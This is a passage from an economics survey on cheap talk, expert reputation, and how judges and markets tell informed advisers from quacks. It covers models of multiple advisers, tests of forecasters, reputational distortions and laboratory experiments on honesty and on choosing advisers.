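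The politician's confession changes what he will do in office, which is what the voter cares about. A quack would gain nothing from a similar confession, because a judge who wants the expert has no use for a known quack.

Informative campaigns do not always help the voter. In this equilibrium, she expects to do only as well as she would with a candidate who admits disagreeing with her. If very few candidates agree with her, she does better when their talk is uninformative. An officeholder she already expects to disagree with her then distorts his policies only a little, and his slight concern for reputation moves them in a direction she likes. For a range of higher prior probabilities that a candidate agrees with her, uninformative talk would lead to more severe distortion, and she is better off when some of the candidates who disagree with her admit it.

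### Two experts with a stake in the decision

Economists have mostly studied advice from several people using models in which the speakers know the truth but want the listener to act on it differently than she would herself. Krishna and Morgan (2001) considered two experts who know the state exactly. If the experts report simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal it, as Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) note in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*.

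When both experts want a higher action than the listener does, she can get both to tell the truth by taking the lower of the two numbers they report. If one expert is honest, the other cannot raise her action by exaggerating and does not want to lower it, so he has no reason to lie.

This arrangement fails if the experts speak in turn. Suppose the true state is 5 but both experts want the listener to choose 6. The first can say 6 and the second can repeat it. Valsecchi reports Krishna and Morgan's more general result that no equilibrium with sequential public messages reveals everything. The listener still benefits from consulting both experts if they are biased in opposite directions. In the judge's game, the judge loses much less when the advisers speak in turn, because the expert remains honest.

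Battaglini (2002) found that two experts can reveal everything, however biased they are, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose one expert wants a larger hospital than the listener does but agrees with her about where to build it, while the other agrees with her about the size but not the location. She can ask the first about location and the second about size. The idea also works when an expert's bias affects both size and location. If his loss is the squared distance between the action and the one he wants, the listener lets his report move her action only at right angles to his bias. Along that line, the best action for him is also the best for her, so he has no reason to lie.

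Noise in the experts' information undermines this method. Valsecchi describes a later paper by Battaglini in which the experts observe the state with independent errors. The listener would then like to combine their information about every dimension, but an expert has a reason to lie when asked about a dimension on which he is biased. Full revelation is impossible in that model, however many experts or dimensions there are.

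In a model by Atakan and colleagues, two experts with the same preferences each choose a study. The decision-maker sees which studies they chose but not the results, and the experts then report to her. In one equilibrium, both choose the same study and report its result honestly, and they do as well as if they could commit in advance to telling the truth.

In their main example, the prior probability of one of two states is 45%, and the experts' preferred study will change it to either 30% or 60%. A single expert would misreport either result if the decision-maker believed him. With two experts, a lie by one makes the reports conflict, so she knows that one has lied but not which. She then assumes the probability is 40% and takes an action that both experts like less than the one she would take after honest reports, whatever the study found. The hardest part of their proof is showing that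 such a punishment always exists when the experts choose the study that is best for them.

Even with cross-checking, the decision-maker may not learn everything. In the same example, the experts would not report honestly if they chose a study that revealed the state for certain, because honest reports would lead her to take the actions they like least.

The judge cannot use this kind of punishment because she has to pick one of the speakers, so rejecting one rewards the other. She also learns little from a conflict between the messages, because a quack who guesses will almost always contradict the expert.

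A listener may gain nothing from a second adviser, even when he could help. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two biased in opposite directions, with cheap talk as a benchmark. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between -1 and 1, and both advisers know it. The listener gains the value of the state if she acts and nothing if she does not, so she wants to act when the state is positive. One adviser wants her to act whenever the state is above -0.4, and the other only when it is above 0.2.

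If she consults only the more eager adviser and follows his recommendation, she gains 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 if she knew the state herself. If both advisers recommend what they want and she acts only when both favor action, she gains 0.24. But in another equilibrium she ignores the cautious adviser. He then has no reason to say anything informative, so she is right to ignore him, and her gain stays at 0.21. A more biased second adviser would not help either. If he opposed action whenever the state was below 0.5, for example, she would follow the eager adviser whenever the two disagreed and again gain 0.21.

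This problem disappears if lying itself makes an adviser worse off. An adviser whom the listener ignored would then report truthfully, which would give her a reason to listen to him. Sanesi and Vaccari show that adding a second source improves her decisions if lying hurts that source enough, compared with the one-source equilibrium their criterion selects. With cheap talk, another speaker may help her learn more, depending on which equilibrium they play.

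| Who competes | For what | What the chooser knows | Resulting distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hörner and Onuchic's expert and quack | The judge's choice | A noisy signal of the state | The expert is honest; the quack imitates his range of messages |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters | A prize for the closest forecast | The true state, afterwards | Exaggeration, which a reader can undo |
| Laslier and Van der Straeten's parties | Votes, with two possible policies | Some information of her own | None, if her information is precise enough |
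| Kartik and colleagues' candidates | Votes, with binding platforms | Only the prior | Exaggeration in one equilibrium |
| Kartik and Van Weelden's candidates | Office and a later reputation | Only how common each type is | Some opponents claim to agree with the voter |
| Krishna and Morgan's experts | Influence over a decision | Only the prior | None in one equilibrium if they report simultaneously; some information is lost if they speak in turn |
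| Atakan and colleagues' experts | Influence over a decision | The prior and which studies they chose | Honest reports, but on studies chosen to suit themselves |
| Sanesi and Vaccari's advisers, when talk is free | Influence over a decision | Only the prior | Each recommends what he wants, or one says nothing useful |

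## Learning whom to trust from track records

If the judge in Hörner and Onuchic's game later learned the true state, one round would be enough to find the expert, because a quack who guesses a number in a continuous range has no chance of being exactly right. Forecasts of uncertain events are harder to check. A dry day does not refute a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance, so the judge has to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened.

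### Testing one forecaster

An obvious test is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which he forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he uses. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this test in the 1980s and showed that someone who reports the true probabilities will pass it in the long run.

Unfortunately, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also be calibrated. Where it rains on half of all days, he can do it by always saying 50%. That requires knowing the average, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that he can be calibrated without knowing even that, whatever the weather does, by choosing his numbers at random in a suitable way.

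Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, attribute results of this kind to a minimax argument. Imagine that an opponent controls the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including any randomness in it, he could report the true probabilities and pass, so every plan has a good reply. Under suitable conditions, the minimax theorem then gives the forecaster a single randomized plan that does as well against any plan the opponent chooses, and he can follow it without knowing anything about the weather.

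Alvaro Sandroni used this idea in 2003 to show that the problem goes well beyond calibration. Later work extended the result to every test that relies only on one person's daily forecasts and almost never fails a truthful expert. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, point out that some tests can stop quacks, but they require predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. For example, the forecaster might have to state on the first day what he would predict after every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Over ten days, that means 1,023 forecasts, of which only ten would apply. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that rarely rejects the truth and a quack cannot reliably pass.

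These impossibility results concern what a judge can guarantee with no prior belief about the weather. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, uses a one-day test to show how a prior can help. A forecaster who gives rain a chance of at least 1/2 passes if it rains, and one who gives it less passes if it stays dry. A quack who picks a side by tossing a coin passes half the time. An expert does no better if the true chance is 1/2, so in the worst case the test is useless. But if the judge thinks all chances of rain are equally likely, she expects an expert to pass 75% of the time. If she initially thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be an expert or a quack, a failure should raise her belief that the forecaster is a quack to two thirds.

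Calibration also ignores how much a forecaster tells the judge. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is the sum of a calibration score and a *refinement* score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest. An expert who knows which days are which has a Brier score of 0.16, and a quack who always says 50% scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in refinement. But a judge who saw only the quack's 0.25 could not tell whether he was ignorant or the weather was unpredictable.

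### Comparing two forecasters

A second forecaster can settle that question. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) studied a judge who hears two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. For each forecaster, she multiplies the probabilities he gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as starting from even odds on which forecaster is informed, updating by Bayes' rule, and picking the likelier one.

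In the example, the weather does what the expert thought more likely on 80% of days. On each such day the odds in his favour grow by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. On the other days they shrink by a factor of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After ten days with eight hits and two misses, they stand at

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9 to 1.

Another ten days like these would raise the odds to about 47 to 1. Luck can still mislead the judge when the record is short. The quack has a 12% chance of being ahead after ten days, but only a 1.4% chance after fifty.

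Could a cleverer quack do better? Suppose the true chance of rain is p and he says q. His product, divided by the expert's, changes by a factor of q/p if it rains and (1 - q)/(1 - p) if it does not. The average factor is

p × q/p + (1 - p) × (1 - q)/(1 - p) = 1,

whatever q he chooses. Since his relative record cannot grow on average, the chance that it is ever twenty times as good as the expert's is at most one in twenty. And when the factor keeps varying around an average of 1, the product tends towards zero, because a fall of 50% takes a rise of 100% to undo. The quack can prevent this only by forecasting nearly what the expert does.

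Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that, for any desired precision, a quack is unlikely to win unless his forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. That number does not depend on the true process or on the quack's strategy. The result requires no prior belief about the process and no predictions about events that never happen.

They also explain why the second forecaster matters. If a coin toss decides whether today's chance of rain is 80% or 20%, the overall chance is 50%. A forecaster who says 50% is telling the truth about one possible process, so a test that passes every truthful forecaster must pass him. His answer looks ignorant only when compared with that of a forecaster who knows how the coin landed.

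Feinberg and Stewart's own test, *cross-calibration*, checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into at least five equal intervals, and each day every forecaster names the interval he thinks contains the chance of rain. A forecaster passes if, for every combination that occurs infinitely often, the long-run frequency of rain falls within his interval. Suppose that on infinitely many days one forecaster says 70–80% and the other says 40–50%. The share of those days on which it rains cannot settle in both intervals, so at least one of them fails.

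An expert who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. If such an expert is present, any given strategy of a quack fails with probability 1 for all true processes except a *category one* set. A category one set is a countable union of *nowhere dense* sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses it. Such a set is small in a topological sense, but it can still have high probability. As Feinberg and Stewart show, a forecaster who follows one fixed process is calibrated on only a category one set of weather sequences, yet that set has probability 1 if the process is the true one.

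Al-Najjar and Weinstein set a limit in advance on how long their likelihood comparison takes, while cross-calibration may take longer for some processes than for others. But they prove only that every quack's strategy is likely to lose on some process, whereas such a strategy fails cross-calibration on most processes. Cross-calibration can also help when everyone is a quack, a case in which one of the quacks still wins the likelihood comparison. In a stricter version of cross-calibration, two quacks who randomize independently cannot both pass except on a category one set of weather sequences, but some true experts also fail this version.

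Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rule can also name the expert the winner after a single day that favours him by only 1.6 to 1. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) instead give each forecaster a score equal to his product divided by the sum of the two products, which would be 62% for the expert here. They prove that this is essentially the only score that treats the forecasters alike and satisfies two conditions on errors. For any small number ε, there is also a number K, the same for all forecasters, such that over any horizon, with probability at least 1 - ε, either the two forecasts are within ε of each other on all but K days or the expert's score eventually settles above 1 - ε.

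No test can always rank the expert first. Suppose the quack says 50% on the first day, when the true chance of rain is 80%, and forecasts correctly from then on. If the first day is dry, he stays ahead forever. This matters little, because his later advice is as good as the expert's. The ranking also only compares forecasters with each other. If rain is a fair coin toss, a forecaster who always says 60% will beat one who always says 10%, though both are wrong.

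All these comparisons assume that the forecasters speak simultaneously. A quack who heard each forecast before giving his own could copy it and might even improve on it. Foster and Hart give a simple procedure that corrects the calibration of anyone's forecasts without losing their refinement.

### When the record misleads

In these tests, the forecasts don't affect the outcome, and the judge always sees it. But advice often affects what happens next, including whether anyone finds out if the advice was right.

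An investor who turns down a start-up never learns whether it would have made money. In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, Camara and Dupuis (2019) showed how this tempts an adviser concerned with his reputation to advise against acting. Suppose a new film has a 40% chance of being good. Half of critics judge films correctly 90% of the time and the other half 60%, and no critic knows which kind he is. People will see the film, and so learn its quality, unless they think its chance of being good is below 20%.

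Suppose a critic likes a film and thinks it is 67% likely to be good. If he praises it, readers who expect him to be honest will go to see it, and on average they will then think him 47% likely to be an able critic. If he pans it, they will think the film 18% likely to be good and stay at home, so nobody can check his review. They will then think him 53% likely to be able, because his review matches what everyone expected. He therefore pans the film even though he likes it. If people were going to see it anyway, they would on average think him only 33% likely to be able after he panned it, so he would give his honest opinion.

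A less respected critic may be more trustworthy here. If readers think only 20% of critics like him are able, a film he reviews badly still has a 26% chance of being good, so they go anyway and find out whether he was right. Because he cannot avoid this check, he does best to say what he thinks. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect.

Advisers can also improve their records by choosing which risks to recommend. In the model of Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, a client always accepts safe advice and sometimes accepts risky advice, and only a risk that she takes produces a visible success or failure. The adviser recommends the risk if its chance of success is at least

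loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus for success + loss from failure).

Suppose a success adds 1 to a junior adviser's career payoff and a failure subtracts 3. With no bonus, he recommends risks that succeed at least 75% of the time. If a senior adviser gains 1 from a success but loses 9 from a failure, his threshold is 90%. Seniors then recommend fewer risks and succeed more often with those they recommend, even if they judge risks no better than juniors. A client who compared their success rates would overrate the seniors. She avoids this mistake when both advisers must forecast the same events. The pattern depends on Lukyanov and Vlasova's assumption that the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success as an adviser's reputation rises. A bonus of 2 for success would lower the junior's threshold to 50%, while the senior would need a bonus of 8 to reach the same threshold.

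A project's failure reveals more about the expert who certified it when the client has worked harder. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Endogenous Vindication*, a project can go ahead only if an expert certifies it, and it succeeds only if it is sound and the client carries it out well. Suppose an able expert's certificate is right 90% of the time and a weak one's 60%, and the two kinds of expert are equally common. A success raises the belief that the expert is able from 50% to 60%, however hard the client worked. If her effort makes a sound project succeed only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the belief to 47%, because she may be to blame. If her effort makes it succeed 90% of the time, a failure lowers the belief to 29%.

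Making the client's effort easier can therefore backfire. The client works harder, so projects are worth more, but the expert risks more by certifying one. If he dislikes uncertainty about his future income enough, he may withhold certificates forever, and then clients gain nothing and nobody learns how able he is. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen, but they don't show that it usually does. Cutting a fixed set-up cost never has this effect, because it doesn't change how hard the client works. Occasional public reports on the expert's other work would eventually reveal his ability, though clients might still lose from the certificates he withheld in the meantime.

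Financial advice can move the prices people use to judge it. In *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014), traders in a sequence each hear a market expert's report and get a private hint about his competence. At first, their trades depend on the hint, so the market learns about him from them. Once his reputation is high enough, traders who hear the report before prices adjust follow it regardless of their hint, provided past prices have not moved far in either direction. The market then learns nothing about him from their trades, and a quack can keep his reputation by reporting as often as a competent expert would.

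This pause in learning does not last. As reports accumulate, they push the price towards an extreme. Eventually the price is so far from what a trader with an unfavourable hint thinks the asset is worth that she trades against the expert. The market then starts learning again and almost always finds out whether he is a fake. According to Silva, a 2019 version of the model allows a fake expert to keep his reputation permanently, because observers see only whether people follow him and never the true value of the asset.

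In Silva's own model, a fake expert keeps his reputation even though everyone sees whether his advice was right, because his clients supply him with information. Silva was thinking of the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard from powerful visitors all over the Greek world. In the main example, each client must choose left or right, and the correct choice depends on her own private clue and the previous client's. With only her own clue, she is right half the time. The fake expert has heard both clues, so his advice is right 75% of the time on average. If a true expert with his own source of knowledge is also right 75% of the time, clients can't tell the two apart by their track records, however long.

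In Silva's equilibrium, a true expert who could be right 90% of the time deliberately gives bad advice about 19% of the time, which lowers his success rate to 75% and makes him harder to tell from a fake expert. He loses nothing by doing so, because every client consults him anyway. This behavior seems less likely if he has a rival to beat or cares how his clients do.

The pretence can benefit clients. If they knew that the expert depended on their clues, a client whose own clue was uninformative would not visit. The expert would then have nothing to add for the next client, and eventually nobody would come. Suppose a visit costs an eighth of what a correct choice is worth. Everyone will keep visiting, and keep him informed, as long as they think there is at most a 50% chance that he is a fake.

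### Admitting ignorance

A record contains only the answers an adviser chose to give, and an honest record should sometimes include "I don't know". Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, asked what would make advisers admit this. In their model, some questions have no answer that anyone could know in advance. A good expert learns the answer if there is one and otherwise learns that there is none. A bad expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. Bluffing leaves the client worse off. If two outcomes are equally likely, a client who knows that nobody can predict which will occur can choose a compromise, worth 0.75 on the model's scale, while a client who believes a guess gets 0.5 on average.

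Suppose half of experts are good, a quarter of questions are answerable, and the client later checks the answer. If everyone were honest, bad experts would always say "I don't know", and good experts would say it when the question was unanswerable. The client would then believe that an expert who said it had a 43% chance of being good. A correct answer would convince her that the expert was good. She might threaten to treat a wrong answer as proof of incompetence, but Backus and Little argue that this threat isn't credible. A good expert facing an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as a bad one, so she should think no worse of a wrong guess than of "I don't know". With an even chance of being right, guessing gives an expected reputation of 71% instead of 43%, so every uninformed expert guesses.

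Now suppose she instead finds out whether the question was answerable. A good expert never needs to answer an unanswerable question, so she can reasonably conclude that anyone who does is bad. If a bad expert guesses, he looks good only when the question was answerable, so his expected reputation is 25%. If he says "I don't know", he looks bad when it was answerable, but when it was not, she still thinks he is 50% likely to be good. His expected reputation is then 37.5%, so he admits his ignorance.

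The check works less well when more questions are answerable. If half are answerable, bad experts guess half the time, though good ones still admit when they have no answer. The check also requires someone who can recognise an unanswerable question. Backus and Little therefore suggest that organisations have experts manage other experts, and point to technology companies that hire academic economists to run research groups.

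### Early and late predictions

The timing of a prediction is another clue to an adviser's reliability. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026), an analyst chooses when, if ever, to predict an event. An expert may learn the outcome at any point before it becomes public, while a quack never does. Analysts know which type they are, and both types benefit from a good reputation while they wait and at the end.

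Their simplest example has two periods and two equally likely outcomes. In equilibrium, an expert makes his prediction as soon as he knows the outcome. A quack must sometimes predict in each period and sometimes stay silent. If only experts chose one of these options, choosing it would prove expertise, and quacks would choose it too. The quack must therefore find all the options equally good, while an expert who knows the outcome early must find predicting then at least as good as waiting. They differ only in that the expert is sure to be right and the quack is right half the time, so a correct early prediction must earn at least as much reputation as a correct late one. To keep the quack indifferent, an early prediction must then carry some immediate penalty compared with silence.

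Suppose an analyst is equally likely to be an expert or a quack, and an expert who does not yet know the outcome has a 50% chance of learning it in each period. The analyst's payoff is the square of the odds that he is an expert. His reputation, the probability that he is an expert, starts at 50%. If he predicts in the first period, it falls to 48.8%, then rises to 65.6% if he is right. If he waits, it rises to 51.3%. Predicting in the second period then lowers it to 47.3%, and being right raises it to only 64.2%. A wrong prediction in either period reveals that he is a quack. If he never predicts, his reputation ends at 56.0%.

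So an early prediction deserves slightly more trust than a late one, and an analyst who has said nothing deserves more trust than one whose prediction is still unresolved. Smirnov and Starkov cite several studies of company earnings forecasts in which earlier forecasts were more informative. Economists have usually explained this pattern by later analysts copying earlier ones, but in this model it occurs with a single analyst.

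The pattern requires that a top reputation be worth disproportionately more than a good one, as it may be for star analysts who attract most of the clients. Otherwise quacks would not risk being wrong when they could stay silent, and predictions could not be spread over time in this way. Apart from some special cases, all predictions in any remaining equilibrium would come on a single date, so their timing would carry no information.

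## What experiments show about speakers and judges

The experiments described here test older theories of reputation or isolate one part of the judge's problem. In none of them did participants play Hörner and Onuchic's game, so the results bear on some of the assumptions behind the honest equilibrium but do not test the equilibrium itself.

### Reporting to look well informed

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, recreated the two-signal model of reputation in a laboratory, using balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core. The core's colour is the state, and the shell's colour is the reporter's signal. Each ball is equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, shell and core always match, while in the other their colours are unrelated. The reporter sees the shell and announces a colour. An evaluator then sees the announcement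 and the core, and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The experimenters paid reporters in proportion to this estimate, and evaluators for its accuracy.

Everyone knew that 60% of the cores were blue in some rounds and 80% in others. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to say so, so the only possible lie was to call an orange shell blue. Expected ability is 1/2 here, so by the formula for two signals, honesty is an equilibrium only up to a prior of 75%. At 60%, honesty is one of several equilibria, but at 80% the only equilibrium is to say "blue" every time.

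The main experiment had 94 participants, who played 64 rounds each. Once they had some experience, reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time at a prior of 60% and 37% at a prior of 80%, a difference in the predicted direction. About 41% of reporters mostly lied at both priors and 15% switched from honesty to lying when the prior rose, and both patterns fit an equilibrium. Another 30% were mostly honest at both priors, even though honesty is not an equilibrium at 80%. At 80%, lying after an orange shell raised a reporter's average rating by about 10 points out of 100. At 60%, honesty led to a rating about 2 points higher than lying did.

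Doubts about the evaluators caused some of the lying at the 60% prior. When another 47 people reported to a computer that treated every report as honest, honesty at that prior rose to about 66%. It did not rise when 48 others reported to a computer that started with no fixed assumption about honesty and learned from past reports. People can therefore fail to reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists.

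Evaluators had trouble working out how often reporters lied. If a reporter says "blue" and the core turns out to be orange, he may have had good information and lied about it. This was more likely at a prior of 80%, where lying was more common, so an evaluator who knew the reporters' habits would have put the chance of good information at 44%. The average estimate was 30%. At a prior of 60%, the corresponding figures were 40% and 35%. Evaluators therefore judged errors more harshly at 80%, even though errors there were weaker evidence of bad information. Meloso and colleagues show that people who mistook accuracy for honesty would learn to behave this way.

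In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024), evaluators never find out who was right. Committees of two decide whether to approve a project that will gain 110 or lose 120 with equal probability. Each member has a two-thirds chance of receiving a perfect signal and otherwise receives noise. If their signals conflict, at least one member has noise, and the committee does better to reject the project. Evaluators should therefore take approval as a sign that the signals agreed, and rate the members more highly. In equilibrium, when their signals conflict, members who care enough about their ratings still approve the project a third of the time.

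The experiment had 282 participants and four treatments, which varied whether members' pay depended on evaluators' ratings and whether members could tell evaluators how confident they were. Evaluators gave higher ratings after approval in all four treatments. When evaluators saw only the decision, the difference was about 15 points if members' pay did not depend on the ratings and 10 points if it did. The equilibrium predictions were 16 and 5 points.

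Contrary to the prediction, committees with conflicting signals approved the project about equally often whether or not the ratings affected their pay, so reputation cannot be the main reason for these decisions. Willingness to take risks may explain some of them, since members who described themselves as more willing to do so were more likely to vote for approval.

Cheap talk also conveyed more than theory predicts. A claim of confidence should be uninformative when everyone who could make it wants a good rating. Members did claim to be "very confident" 71% of the time when ratings affected their pay, compared with 28% when they did not. But only about half of the members whose pay depended on ratings revealed almost nothing about whether their signals had conflicted, and the others revealed some information. When evaluators had these statements, their average rating was close to the true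 share of well-informed members, and without them it was 4 to 7 points too low.

Both experiments support part of the theory of belief-based rewards. Speakers become less informative when they care what others think of them, but many remain more honest than their incentives warrant. A real expert in the judge's game might likewise tell the truth even if the judge's selection rule didn't make honesty his best plan.

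### Telling listeners what they want to hear

Listeners may also want certain claims to be true. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether speakers take advantage of this. American social media users read factual questions with a political slant, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens, and estimated how likely each of two answers was. A sender who knew the right answer then sent either that answer or the wrong one, and the receiver estimated the chance that the message was true. Only some senders earned more when this estimate was higher. Thaler also varied whether the truth suited the receiver's party and whether the sender knew the receiver's party.

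If receivers are rational, the game has an equilibrium in which senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. In the experiment, however, paying senders to be believed raised the share of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 29%. Paid senders were 7.1 points more likely to lie when the lie suited the receiver's party than when the truth did, even among receivers who had given the same prior. This differs from the pandering in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, where advisers shade their reports towards what the listener already thinks likely. Unpaid senders did not tailor their messages to the receiver's party. Receivers thought paid and unpaid senders equally truthful, so they did not allow for the incentive to lie.

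A second experiment tested the receivers' bias directly. Each receiver gave a number that she thought was equally likely to be above or below the correct answer. A computer then told her that the answer was higher, or that it was lower, and she estimated the chance that this was true. Since she considered both messages equally likely, she should have said 50% to either. Receivers trusted the message more when it favoured their party, as they had in an earlier experiment by Thaler. Senders expected this bias and overestimated it. Those paid to be believed were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it favoured the receiver's party than when the truth did. On political questions, most senders were willing to pay to learn the receiver's party.

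Thaler's informed senders lie to look truthful, which the expert in Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium never does. But Thaler's senders had no rival, their reward depended directly on the receiver's belief, and the receiver had no separate signal that could expose a lie. The results cast more doubt on the assumption that the judge uses Bayes' rule and cares only about finding the expert.

Other evidence suggests that the wish to persuade can make people more honest. In *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), senders recorded true and false video messages about news events, and mistakenly expected the true ones to be more believable. Most senders who were asked to persuade told the truth even when paid to lie, while most of those who weren't asked to persuade lied when paid to. These results conflict less with Thaler's than they seem to, because about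 70% of the messages from Thaler's paid senders were true. Speakers may also find it easier to judge which lie will appeal to a listener when they know her politics.

### Picking the wrong adviser

*'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023), the closest experiment to the judge's problem, asked 600 people in England and Wales to choose between two computerised advisers. Participants first answered ten economics questions, each with two possible answers, and saw both advisers' answers. One adviser, the "Expert", always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The other, the "Populist", gave whichever answer had been more popular in a pilot study, and was right four times out of ten. Participants knew all this, but not which adviser was which. They then picked one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they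 picked the Populist.

Only 32.5% of the participants chose the Expert, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most chose the adviser who had agreed with them more often. Excluding ties, about 85% of choices fitted this rule.

Agreement is good evidence only for someone who knows enough. Suppose a participant has a 50% chance of being right about a question, and 70% of the public give the popular answer. If one adviser agrees with her and the other does not, the odds are

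(0.7 × 0.5) to (0.5 × 0.3),

or seven to three, that the one who agrees is the Populist. She should trust him only if her own chance of being right is above 70%. Participants were right about 5.4 times out of ten on average, but many were confident in their mistakes. On one question, two thirds of them gave the wrong answer with at least 70% confidence. Given the beliefs they reported in the basic treatment, Bayes' rule would have led them to the Expert only 28.5% of the time, so their poor choices there were largely a result of misplaced confidence.

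That excuse does not apply in the other two treatments. In one, participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly. Since the Expert is always right, he must have agreed with them exactly that many times. A participant who scored five, and shared five answers with one adviser and seven with the other, could be certain that the first was the Expert. Yet only 42% chose him. In the last treatment, participants saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, in case pride had stopped them from choosing an adviser who contradicted them. In this treatment 34% chose the Expert, so pride does not seem to be the explanation.

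Unlike the judge in Hörner and Onuchic's model, whose signal is right on average, these judges often had private information that was wrong in the same direction as everyone else's. They also failed, unlike the model's judge, to use what they knew about how the Populist's answers were chosen. Because neither adviser had any choice in what to say, the experiment cannot show what a strategic quack would say to such people or whether an expert would remain honest.

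### Recognising true news

Hörner and Onuchic take their evidence from *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024), which reports 11 surveys with about 15,000 Americans between 2019 and 2022. Respondents saw three true and three false statements about recent events in the federal government and had 60 seconds to choose the true ones. They received a dollar if they got all three right. The true statements came from the stories journalists had picked as the month's most important. The same journalists made up some of the false statements, and the rest were rumours that the fact-checking website Snopes had rejected.

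From these choices, Angelucci and Prat estimated that 82% of people would pick the true story if shown one typical true story and one typical false one. About 47% would be at least 90% sure of the true story, 3% would be equally sure of the false one, and the rest would be uncertain. Partisans are about 2 percentage points more likely to pick a true story that reflects well on their party than one that does not. People over 52 are 6 points more likely to pick the true story than younger people. An older, richer, white male graduate is 18 points more likely to pick it than someone who differs from him in all five respects.

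Hörner and Onuchic treat these social differences as a plausible sign of differences in background knowledge. In their theory of unequal learning, people with more background knowledge learn more from the same reports. The survey is compatible with this theory but does not test it, because respondents chose among statements rather than speakers and nobody observed what they had read beforehand. The journalists were also told not to invent statements that seemed related to the true ones, although Hörner and Onuchic describe the stories as true and false accounts of the same events. A respondent who had heard that the Senate acquitted Donald Trump could remember it without weighing one account against another.

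Memory is a serious rival explanation, because a respondent's chance of success fell by 2 to 3 points for every month after the events, and general knowledge of politics should not fade that quickly. Older and better-educated people may have done better because they follow the news more closely. The social differences remained when Angelucci and Prat controlled for reported media habits, but these reports are only a rough guide to which stories people noticed.

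The design may also have favoured some groups. The time limit rewarded fast readers and people used to taking tests. The main analysis left out the 17% of respondents who did not choose exactly three statements. Mainstream journalists decided which stories mattered, so someone who followed other kinds of news could score badly without being a poor judge of sources.

The size of the contrast with partisanship depends partly on the comparison, because the 18-point gap combines five characteristics. Age, the largest single one, has about three times the effect of partisanship. Respondents also rated the average story as close to neutral between the parties, so partisanship might matter more for sharply partisan claims. Angelucci told the American Economic Association that people who agree on what is true still draw completely different conclusions from it.

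### Do judges favour the more extreme claim?

In the honest equilibrium, the judge has to favour extreme claims enough that the quack doesn't prefer moderate ones. With a noise bound of 0.3, a bluff of 0 is consistent with her signal twice as often as a bluff at either end of the scale. To make the two equally attractive to the quack, she must pick him 90% of the time when an extreme bluff is consistent with her signal, but only 45% of the time when a moderate one is. None of these studies measured whether judges favour extreme claims in this way.

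Renes and Visser's evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that took the risky decision, which was real evidence that the members' signals had agreed. This differs from the judge's preference for extreme claims, which operates when the evidence favours neither speaker. In the experiment of Meloso and colleagues, evaluators already knew the right answer when they rated reporters. At a prior of 60%, they gave an average rating of 58.6 to a correct report of orange, the rarer colour, and 54.4 to a correct report of the common one. A report of orange could not be a lie. Given how often reporters lied by reporting the common colour, the difference should have been about 10 points, so evaluators gave too little credit for the unexpected report.

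The evidence on choosing between claims mostly points the other way. Alysandratos and colleagues' participants preferred the adviser who agreed with them, though they were not choosing between equally plausible claims. Thaler's receivers were, and they leaned towards the one that suited their party. Congenial claims are not always moderate, since a partisan may welcome something far-fetched. But a quack who knows his audience can often guess what it would like to hear, just as he can guess that a moderate number will probably be consistent.

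The opposite preference among judges would matter a good deal. Suppose the noise bound is 0.3 and the judge always picks the more moderate of two consistent messages, so the quack always says 0. If the state is 0.2, an honest expert wins only when 0 is inconsistent with the judge's signal, which happens a third of the time. If he also says 0, the judge cannot tell the two apart and he wins half the time, so her preference gives him a reason to lie. If the judge instead tossed a coin whenever both messages were consistent, the expert would stay honest, and a quack who kept to the middle would raise the judge's error rate only from 13.5% to 15%.

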